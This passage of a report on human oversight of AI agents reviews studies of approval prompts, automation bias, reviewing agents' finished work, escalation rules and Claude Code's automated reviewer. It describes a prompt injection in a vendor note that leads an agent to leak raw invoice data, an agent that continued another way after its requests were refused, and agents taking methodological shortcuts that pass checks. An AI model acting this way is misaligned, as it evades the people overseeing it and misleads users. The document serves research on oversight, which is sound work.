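After adjusting for differences between actions and their order, Yan found that the group with self-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the filter, but this difference was no longer reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

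Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so they left most decisions for later. Under the "ask" rules, they had to decide on 199 cases of overreach during the day, and they approved 133. Only 15 cases went through automatically under an "allow" rule.

"Ask" could be a sensible choice for spending money, because the day included both a ride the user needed and a lounge pass nobody had requested. It made less sense for private information, where every action in the script was overreach. "Never" would have blocked all of those actions without blocking anything the user needed, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants also approved some actions that they had said before the task the assistant should never take. They were asked about such actions 56 times during the day and approved them 24 times.

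It isn't clear why this group approved so often. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already been careful. The approval rate in the table's last column also leaves out cases stopped by a "never" rule, so it gives less weight to the strictest people. But that can't explain why the group blocked a smaller share of overreach, because that share includes the automatic blocks.

Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, to bring it closer in size to the others. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, so self-reports are a poor measure of how much control people actually have.

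### Why 14% in one study and 60% in the other?

Harmful requests were much rarer in Anthropic's experiment than in Yan's simulated day, where overreach made up 39% of the actions and participants had good reason to expect it. In Anthropic's experiment, a tester who had already answered 50 ordinary prompts had little reason to expect a harmful one next.

Yan's participants could also understand what they were approving, because each request described the action in everyday language and gave the data, recipient or amount. The testers had to recognise danger in the text of a command while working on a coding task. Yan's participants had no other work to do and had just answered eight questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do on its own.

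Fatigue probably accounts for only a small part of the gap. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, and Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

The two rates also measure different decisions. In Yan's study, an action counted as overreach if it went beyond the task, even if the participant might welcome it. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, while 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Someone who approved the call may have read the request and liked the idea. If we leave out the call, this group blocked about 68% of the remaining overreach.

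In Hossain and colleagues' study of approval prompts, where half the requests were malicious, people shown an ordinary prompt refused 45% of the harmful requests, which falls between the other two results. Nobody has varied rarity, wording and competing work separately in one experiment, so it is uncertain how much each matters. The refund clerk resembles both groups in part, because she reads plain requests that include amounts, but she sees a great many requests and few of them are wrong.

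### What people say about approving

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of careful code reviewers often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The developers were somewhat more careful with sensitive actions. About 21% often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or connected services. But 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents.

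One possible explanation is that experienced users watch the agent work and interrupt it instead of reading prompts. In the survey, 57% said they watched the output and stepped in when needed. Approving a familiar, low-risk request without close review can also be reasonable, and the survey didn't cover which approvals had turned out badly.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

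Some interviewees had seen so many similar requests that they no longer paid attention, and one said there were too many to go through. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. With three hours to deliver, one developer would skip reading, test the result and ship it. Others were less careful because the agent was working in a sandbox, which is a better reason, since a mistake there can do less damage.

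Many people try to save their attention for risky requests. In the survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This works only if the prompt shows the risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the study's 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

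Refusing a request may not stop the action either. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusal. In the refund shop, a clerk who refuses a payment needs to know that the agent can't pay the same customer some other way.

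### Do people review plans more carefully?

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but the two percentages measure different decisions.

A plan covers a whole task, while a permission request covers one step. If a user had an independent 3% chance of rejecting each request, a task with 16 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one rejection. The number of requests in a task could therefore produce a gap of this size even if people read plans and requests equally carefully.

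People may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A developer might prefer a different library or want a smaller change. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm.

Nor would approving the plan have stopped the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, which appeared partway through the work.

### Prompts that state the consequence

An action can look harmless on its own but complete something the user has forbidden. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the recipient is correct, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

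Their alternative prompt shows the user's original restriction and the exact file and recipient. It also describes the combined effect of the agent's steps, in this case that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and links to the supporting records. It includes no recommendation on whether to refuse.

They tested four prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

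| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

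Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log (95% interval, 19.7 lower to 3.8 higher). When the harm depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either prompt.

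Better prompts also take more time and lead people to refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose a clerk answers 1,000 requests, one of which is harmful. If the rates in the table applied, switching from the short description to the consequence prompt would raise her chance of stopping the harmful one from 45% to 76%. It would also add almost five hours of work and about 58 refusals of legitimate requests. That might be worthwhile for large payments, but probably not for $10 refunds. Her actual detection rate would probably be lower with either prompt, because half the requests in the study were harmful, compared with one in 1,000 here.

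The consequence statement comes from monitoring software, which can be wrong. In a separate test, the software flagged 107 of 120 steps that broke the user's restrictions. If it misses one, the clerk may get a clear and reassuring account of a harmful action, and automation bias could lead the clerk to approve it. Hossain and colleagues say a study with deliberately wrong summaries is a necessary next step.

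### Training, colleagues and planted requests

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong advice from an automated aid, but not how often they missed events when the aid gave no alert. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, which fits Sagan's warning about social shirking.

Since people tend to miss things that are rare, another remedy is to plant harmless fakes so that requests that look harmful are more common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried for improving detection of rare targets. The only one that worked was to insert short periods with many targets and tell people whether they had found them, but it also increased false alarms.

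*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Students found more of these targets when the researchers added 50 trials with a planted T and feedback, either scattered among the ordinary trials or grouped in the middle with some empty trials. False alarms stayed rare.

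Later experiments in the same paper suggest that the method works by making targets seem more common, and that it helps mainly with targets that resemble the planted ones. If the shop plants only refunds with an extra zero, the clerk may catch more of those but no more of the payments to the wrong customer. The shop would need to plant fakes of every kind of mistake it wants the clerk to catch.

The shop might also need a lot of fake harmful requests. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, it would have to add about 110 fakes to every 1,000 real requests to bring the harmful share up to 10%. A smaller number would still be useful for measurement, since 100 fakes would be enough to estimate a detection rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points. The shop could plant them without putting any money at risk by using Anthropic's method of changing only the text of a prompt.

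## Do people find the errors in an agent's finished work?

People miss many of the errors in an agent's finished work. In one 2026 experiment they caught about half of the wrong answers, and in another, people who looked only at the agent's output were right in one session out of ten. Someone at an approval gate judges a single step before it happens, while a reviewer of finished work has to find out what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it left out, often from a record the agent wrote itself.

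That record can be very long. Passi and Singh describe a run in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user who wanted to check every step would have to read 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour. Even a full log may not show why an agent chose a tool or ignored a constraint. The user can ask the agent afterwards, but its explanation may be wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

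### Right number, wrong method

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory averages each fly's speeds first, then averages across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the range the team had decided to accept.

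The team checked the agent's method and found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Checking only the output would not always catch this shortcut. Suppose the flies' speeds follow a bell curve with an average of 10 mm per second and a standard deviation of 3 mm per second, and the team accepts any answer within 1 mm per second of the average. The speed of a single fly picked at random would then pass about 26% of the time.

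The lead researcher also described an error in another task, in which the agent labels the moments when a walking fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without an error message and the graph looks plausible, but every label is on the wrong frame.

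He can quickly check for some faults in this task by plotting the left and right legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the plot doesn't show this, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the legs would still alternate if the labels were one frame late, so he would need another check to catch that, such as comparing a few labels with the video.

These cases show why a reviewer needs to know the accepted method as well as the expected answer. They all come from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh don't estimate how common such errors are.

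### Three studies at Microsoft Research

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, with twelve employees of a large technology firm in each. In the first, described earlier, about half of the completed attempts gave a wrong result.

The hardest task was working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

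#### Three ways to summarise a run

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter summaries of the agent's work by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A citation summary explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the task's requirements, each marked as met or not.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
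|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this, since it showed a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent had carried them out properly.

The ranking is uncertain because each summary came with its own tasks, and some tasks may have been easier to judge than others. The gap between 39% and 65% is six judgements out of 23.

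#### The redesigned display

In the third study, twelve new people compared Magentic-UI's usual display with one that added requirements, assumptions and links to the relevant parts of the record. Each person judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Usual display | Redesigned display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
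| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People who found an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new display. Dividing 41 seconds by the standard deviation of their times, about 62 seconds, gives roughly 0.67, which the correction for small samples reduces to 0.65. The minus sign means that people took less time with the new display. The researchers call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

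The new display didn't help people catch more errors. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose only because people rejected two correct answers with the usual display and none with the new one. In the residual-error model, the detection rate stayed at 54% and the false-alarm rate fell from 8% to zero.

People who missed an error were also more confident with the new display. The researchers suspect that its green check marks contributed. The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's own record, so if the agent falsely claimed to have met a requirement, the reviewer saw a check mark beside that requirement. Overconfidence could matter in the refund shop if it stopped the clerk from asking a colleague about a doubtful case, but the study didn't test whether people's confidence affected what they did.

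Samples this small leave a lot of uncertainty. The interval for accuracy ranges from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the intervals for time include zero. The interval for confidence is the only one that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. An experiment with two separate groups would need about 485 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy effect of 0.18. Participants could also use a web browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

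### Remembering the steps and judging the result

A reviewer can know what an agent did and still misjudge the result. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team that surveyed developers) asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review office tasks that an agent had finished, such as screening CVs or sorting customer reviews. In half of the sessions, people had the chat, a list of completed steps and the output. In the other half, they also had a workflow view, a diagram of the agent's steps where they could open each step, see its inputs and outputs, and run it again.

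| Measure | Chat only | With workflow view |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's main steps recalled | 78% | 94% |
| Questions about the process answered correctly | 57% | 82% |
| Result judged correctly | 7 of 23 sessions (30%) | 15 of 23 sessions (65%) |

With only the chat, people remembered more than three quarters of the agent's steps but misjudged most of the results. With the workflow view, they remembered nearly all of the steps but still misjudged about a third of the results.

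The diagram helped more with some errors than with others. In one job, the agent sent the relevant news articles to a spreadsheet and the irrelevant ones to Slack, when it should have done the reverse. The diagram showed this, and correct judgements rose from one in six to five in six. In another, the agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as a location in Europe. The diagram showed that the agent had screened the CVs but not that the place didn't exist, and correct judgements rose only from two in six to three in six.

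The hardest error to find was an omission. The agent read the customer reviews already in a spreadsheet but didn't use them to filter out duplicates before adding new reviews. None of the five people with only the chat noticed this, but two of the six with the diagram did.

In the mixed-up articles case, the agent followed its instructions, but the prompt had swapped the two groups. A reviewer who compared the output only with the prompt would approve it. The clerk faces the same problem if a colleague tells the refund agent to return the price of "the kettle" when the customer bought two, so she needs to check the original complaint as well as the instruction.

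Wu and colleagues also recorded how people checked. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared different sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23. One participant saw three CVs in a folder and three rows in the spreadsheet and assumed the job had worked. Participants chose how to check, so careful people may have been more likely both to compare sources and to find errors.

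The study couldn't measure how often people flag correct work as wrong, because every job in it contained an error. The diagram could also have made people more suspicious of correct work, and a follow-up that included correct jobs could test this.

### Linking an account to its evidence

A long record of an agent's work may contain only a few decisions that the user needs to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that tries to find them. The software splits the record into pieces, links each piece to its source, and groups the pieces that belong to the same activity, such as a user's request and the agent's action and reply. It uses fixed rules for this sorting because a language model might invent something. A language model then reads the organised record and lists decisions for the user to check, each with its evidence.

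The researchers tested eight models on 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did. The models saw only the record from before the objection. Claude Sonnet 5 cited at least one relevant piece of evidence in 48% of sessions with the raw record and 60% with the organised record. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55% and 61%.

Longer sessions made the task harder. For three of the models, the average rate with the raw record fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Organising the record raised the rate by about 11 points in the longest sessions, less than half of the 25-point drop.

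Another test used 500 changes that altered how software behaved without making its existing tests fail. In the paper's example, a program that should count only exact answers instead accepts ones with a similar meaning. The organised record raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating such changes from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining them stayed at 0.60. So finding the evidence and understanding it are partly separate problems for software too.

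Sun and colleagues also added their review method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran five research tasks adapted from known failures. In one, a test of a connection to an outside service passed without contacting the service, because it reused a stored response. In another, a model's score improved because its training data included test data. Codex told the user about all five problems with the added review and none without it.

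The study did not test whether these linked accounts help people judge results better. In the third Microsoft study, having links did not help people catch more errors, even though researchers had prepared the links by hand, presumably better than software would.

### How well do people review agents' code?

Much of the evidence about reviewing agents' work comes from software, where programmers submit a change as a "pull request" that others review before merging it into the project. After adjusting for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions, METR (2026) found that they would not merge roughly half of the agent-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. The Decoder reports that four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes. According to LeadDev, the researchers mixed in human-written changes known to be good as a baseline.

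A reviewer who trusted the tests alone would have accepted about twice as many changes as the maintainers did. A rejected change didn't necessarily contain a bug, because maintainers also care about how easy code is to read and maintain. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit. The study also can't show how many defects the maintainers missed, because it used their decisions as the standard.

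Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers write the tests in a pull request for one particular solution, so the tests may reject a different solution that works.

#### What reviewers notice

Reviewers seem to ask fewer questions about agents' code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code were about understanding the code, compared with 17% of their comments on agent-written code. People may be reading agents' code less closely, or they may see less point in asking questions when no human author will answer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code, which suggests that at least some of them read it closely.

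*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent received an average of 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 requests for changes. These averages don't show whether reviewers requested changes often enough, because we don't know how many of the pull requests contained defects.

Bugs that appear later provide some evidence of what reviewers missed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to merged changes and found that bugs became less strongly associated with agents' changes over time. Reviewers may have learned where agents go wrong, or the agents may have improved. Planting known bugs avoids this ambiguity. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) did this with 917 students. They completed about 90% of their programming sessions successfully, but that figure measures finished exercises, not bugs noticed.

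#### Should AI take over the review?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agents' code offers no real assurance, because people approve code that looks right and passes its tests, and that coding agents can review it at least as well. The first claim fits what people did in the office-job study. But METR's maintainers rejected many changes that had passed their tests, so experts with a reason to look closely can find problems that tests miss. Less experienced reviewers may find fewer. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported the largest productivity gains from AI and the most difficulty reviewing its output.

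There is also evidence against leaving review entirely to AI. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looked at instruction files, in which developers write rules for coding agents. Given the same files, three AI reviewers found between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. Nearly a quarter of the people's comments were about something missing, compared with about 5% of the AI reviewers'. The AI reviewers wrote far more about formatting than people did.

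The comparison is biased towards human reviewers because it scores the AI against the concerns they raised, giving it no credit for valid concerns they missed. Instruction files also differ from code because no test can show whether a rule should exist. The result supports using both human and AI reviewers on instruction files, but it provides little evidence about which finds more bugs in code.

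#### When a missed error becomes the next starting point

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each of which built on the code left by the one before. Hidden tests showed which earlier mistakes had gone unnoticed. When the earlier work had passed verification, every model built on it almost as well as on human developers' code, with a gap of less than about four percentage points. All of the models failed far more often when nobody had verified the earlier work.

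A reviewer who waits until the end of such a chain may have to correct several errors that all came from one. In the refund shop, an agent that records the wrong price for a kettle on Monday could use it for every kettle refund that week. The clerk would save more by checking the price on Monday than by reviewing all the refunds on Friday.

### Which aids improve accuracy?

#### Explicit requirements

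A list of requirements lets the reviewer notice what is missing, which a list of the agent's actions can't do. The evidence that it improves accuracy is weak. The specification did best in the exploratory Microsoft study, but the display built on it didn't help people catch more errors.

Who fills in the checklist probably matters. If the agent does, the checklist repeats the agent's claims in a more convincing form. The shop could instead write the checklist in advance and have the clerk complete it, confirming for herself that the order belongs to the customer, the photograph shows damage and the refund doesn't exceed the price paid. This would take longer, and none of these studies tested it.

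#### Independent tests

Automated tests can improve accuracy without relying on the reviewer's attention, but only for the faults they cover and only if they are independent of the agent. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* points out that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, so the AI usually writes the code and its tests together. If the AI has misunderstood the task, it may build the same mistake into both, and the tests will pass.

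An agent's mistakes are often in its tests. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 105 occasions when an AI wrote code for a project it had built entirely by itself. On 15 of them, the AI made a mistake that it corrected before saving the work to the project's history. Eight of these mistakes were in the tests, four were in the code, and three were failures to update the tests after a correct change.

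Even good tests can miss defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on how programmers check an agent's work, used defects that passed every visible check but broke a less obvious requirement or caused a failure in an unusual case. Participants could find these defects only by reading the code closely, thinking through the requirements or running their own tests.

For refunds, a simple program could compare each payment with the order database and block any going to the wrong customer. Suppose such payments make up 40% of the agent's errors and the program catches all of them, while the clerk catches 54% of the rest. Together they would catch 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.54, or about 72%, of the errors. The gain would be smaller if the clerk checked less carefully because the program was there.

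#### Source links

Links to evidence make work easier to check, and people check more when checking is easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with an AI's answer when verifying it was easier or the stakes were higher. It also cites a review by Fok and Weld, who concluded that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer.

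So far, the evidence from agents suggests a gain in speed more than in accuracy. One reason may be that links lead only to the sources the agent used. A participant in the second Microsoft study complained that citations forced users to follow the agent's path, so they couldn't check its answer against other sources. If the refund agent never opened the customer's second email, its account won't link to that email. The shop could fix this by having ordinary software attach every message and order from the customer.

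#### Judging before seeing the answer

Having the clerk judge before seeing the agent's answer keeps the clerk from copying it. A 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that features that make people think before they accept an AI's answer can reduce overreliance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite this study and suggest that designers try such features, but they didn't test any in their own displays, so the effect on reviews of long agent runs is unknown.

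Judging first takes a lot of time because the clerk has to redo most of the work. At three minutes each, a random sample of 50 refunds would take two and a half hours. Judging first is therefore more practical for samples and large payments than for every refund.

When the two disagree, the clerk may be the one who is wrong. In the earlier example, she decides 90% of cases correctly and the agent 96%. If their mistakes are independent, then out of 1,000 refunds, only the clerk would be right in 36 and only the agent in 96. If she overruled the agent every time they disagreed, she would add more errors than she removed. A disagreement should therefore lead to a second look at the order, ideally by someone who doesn't know which answer came from the agent.

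## Can software decide which steps need a person?

Software can choose the steps that need a person only as well as it can judge which steps are likely to go wrong. The agent can judge this itself and stop to ask, or a separate automated reviewer can check each action. In 2026 tests, agents didn't ask most of the necessary questions. One widely used automated reviewer did well on ordinary work but missed most unauthorised actions when requests were ambiguous.

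### When a question is worth its cost

Asking a person takes time, so it pays only when it prevents a larger expected loss. In the notation of the residual-error model, the agent should escalate a step (hand it to a person) when

p × L × dr > c

Here p is the probability that the step is wrong, L is the loss if it goes ahead, dr is the chance that the person notices and fixes the mistake, and c is the cost of asking, including the delay. Suppose a wrong payment would cost the shop $1,000, the clerk would notice and fix 60% of mistakes, and a review costs $6. Asking is worthwhile when p exceeds 6 / (1,000 × 0.6), which is 1%.

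The threshold falls as the amount at stake rises, from 25% for a $40 refund to 2.5% for a $400 refund and 0.05% for a $20,000 payment. A fixed gate at $100 depends only on the amount, so it sends the clerk a $400 refund that is almost certainly right and skips a $40 refund with a 30% chance of being wrong. Under the rule, the clerk would check only the $40 refund.

The threshold also depends on how well the reviewer performs. If the clerk fixed only 13.6% of mistakes, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, the threshold for the $1,000 payment would rise to 4.4%. It also rises if she spoils correct payments. If she fixes 60% of mistakes but spoils 1% of correct payments, at a cost of $1,000 each, asking her saves money only when p is above 2.6%.

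### When the probability is wrong

The rule depends on the probability that a payment is wrong, which the software can rarely observe directly. Software is calibrated if, of all the payments it rates as 3% likely to be wrong, about 3% are wrong. If it rates those payments at 0.5% instead, it never asks a person about the $1,000 ones, and the shop loses an average of $12 more on each than if it had asked. If it rates $1,000 payments at 3% when only 0.5% are wrong, it requests needless reviews that cost the shop an average of $3 each.

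Calibration alone isn't enough. In the earlier example, the agent got 23% of split-parcel refunds wrong and 0.5% of the others, or 5% overall. Software that estimated a 5% chance of error for every refund would be calibrated, but it couldn't tell which refunds need a person. If each mistake cost $100, the threshold would be 10%, so the software would never send a refund to the clerk, even though the clerk ought to see every split-parcel refund.

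The probabilities are also hard to check, because the shop learns the right answer mainly for the refunds the clerk reviews. If the agent is overconfident, it sends her few cases, and the shop sees little evidence of the agent's mistakes. The shop can correct for this by having her also check a random sample of the refunds the agent didn't send her.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a method for training a model to decide which cases to hand over to a person. A simpler system hands over the cases where the model is least sure of its answer. Learning to defer also uses records of how people decided similar cases, so the model can learn where a person is likely to do better.

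The difference matters when a case is hard for everyone. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether a kettle is cracked, the agent may well be wrong, but looking at the same photograph won't help the clerk decide. In another case, the agent might be only slightly unsure, but the clerk could settle it in seconds because she remembers talking to the customer.

This training needs people's decisions on all kinds of cases, including those the software would normally handle itself. It is also simplest for a single decision, such as labelling an X-ray. An agent makes a chain of decisions, and it has to choose when to ask a person as well as whether to ask.

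### Agents that ask for help

In its February 2026 study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic compared how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification with how often users interrupted it, across 500,000 sessions. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Interruptions also rose with complexity, but more slowly. According to Cosmic, a software vendor, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

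When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for the stops, only 11% were to ask for approval before an action. Another 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 13% to clarify a vague request.

Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the numbers. The rate of questions can't show whether Claude asks the right questions at the right moments, because an agent that asked badly chosen questions more often on complex tasks would produce the same pattern. Testing this requires tasks where researchers know in advance which questions are necessary.

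#### Missed and needless questions

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, with 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone. In one task, the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can work out the restaurant from past bookings, but it has to ask about the time and the number of guests. The test measures recall, the share of necessary details that the agent asked for, and precision, the share of its questions that were necessary.

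Claude Opus 5 asked for about 44% of the necessary details, the best recall of the seven agents. The other six asked for between 11% and 26%. Precision ranged from 60% to 77%, so even agents that asked very little wasted 23% to 40% of their questions. Claude Opus 5 carried out 92% of the required operations, such as making a booking, but got every detail right in only 48% of tasks.

Telling agents to clarify first raised both recall and the share of tasks done correctly, but lowered precision. The test may exaggerate the harm of not asking. Where they could, its designers chose hidden answers that differed from the app's default settings, but real users may often be happy with the defaults.

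*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines the two measures into one score:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a high score by asking about everything, because its precision would be very low. But the formula weights recall and precision equally, while a missed question may cost a business far more than a needless one. Suppose 100 questions are necessary, each question asked costs $6, and each necessary question missed costs $100. An agent with 44% recall and 66% precision scores 0.53 and costs about $6,000. An agent with 90% recall and 36% precision scores slightly less, 0.51, but costs $2,500.

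Newer models don't clearly ask better questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with simulated users who left some requirements unstated. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% were about a missing requirement, 53% about something the user had already stated, and 23% about neither. Four models did better in runs where they asked a question than in runs of the same task where they didn't, and five did worse.

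Some of the repeated questions may have been useful confirmations. When users asked to review an action first, agents asked a question in 78% of runs, compared with 16% when users told them to go ahead. Because agents asked no question in the other 22% of runs where users wanted a review, the shop has reason to enforce its reviews with a gate rather than an instruction. The simulated users were also unreliable, since 9% of their answers contradicted the task.

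An agent can also ask too late. A refund agent, for example, might already have paid the customer by the time it asks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three older models incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through their actions, respectively.

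Training can make agents better at deciding when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a training method whose agent asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of cases across vague and clear instructions. Other methods with similar asking rates differed considerably in how often they judged correctly. But people don't always agree on when a question is needed. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), human annotators agreed that a question was necessary in only 10 of the 13 tasks that the benchmark's designers had labelled ambiguous.

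### How an automated reviewer works

An agent that doesn't realise it is overstepping won't ask for approval, so some products have separate software check its actions. One example is Claude Code's auto mode, the automated reviewer in the 1,053-tester experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains its design.

The agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because users can inspect those edits through version control. The reviewer, itself a language model, checks all other actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services.

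The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic hid the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to approve a bad action. The reviewer caught less overreach when Anthropic included the explanations and results. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, the reviewer missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

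*Intent Contracts* (2026) points out that a reviewer has to reconstruct the agent's interpretation from the command and the user's words. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels one particular job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or guessed it. The paper has the agent state its intention before acting, and treats that statement as a claim to check.

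By August, Anthropic had given the reviewer some facts that don't come from the agent's own account. These include whether code is about to go to a public or private repository, and whether there are unsaved changes that a command could discard.

A review can lead to three outcomes:

- The reviewer allows the action, and it runs.
- The reviewer blocks the action and gives the agent a reason. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user.
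- After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If it is running with no user present, it stops.

The last of these differs from the escalation rule because it counts blocks regardless of how much is at stake. Three false alarms over trivial commands bring in the user, but one blocked attempt to delete a database may not. Still, it saves the user's attention. If the reviewer blocks 0.4% of safe actions, an agent would take about 5,000 safe actions, on average, before false alarms alone added up to twenty blocks.

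### How often the reviewer is wrong

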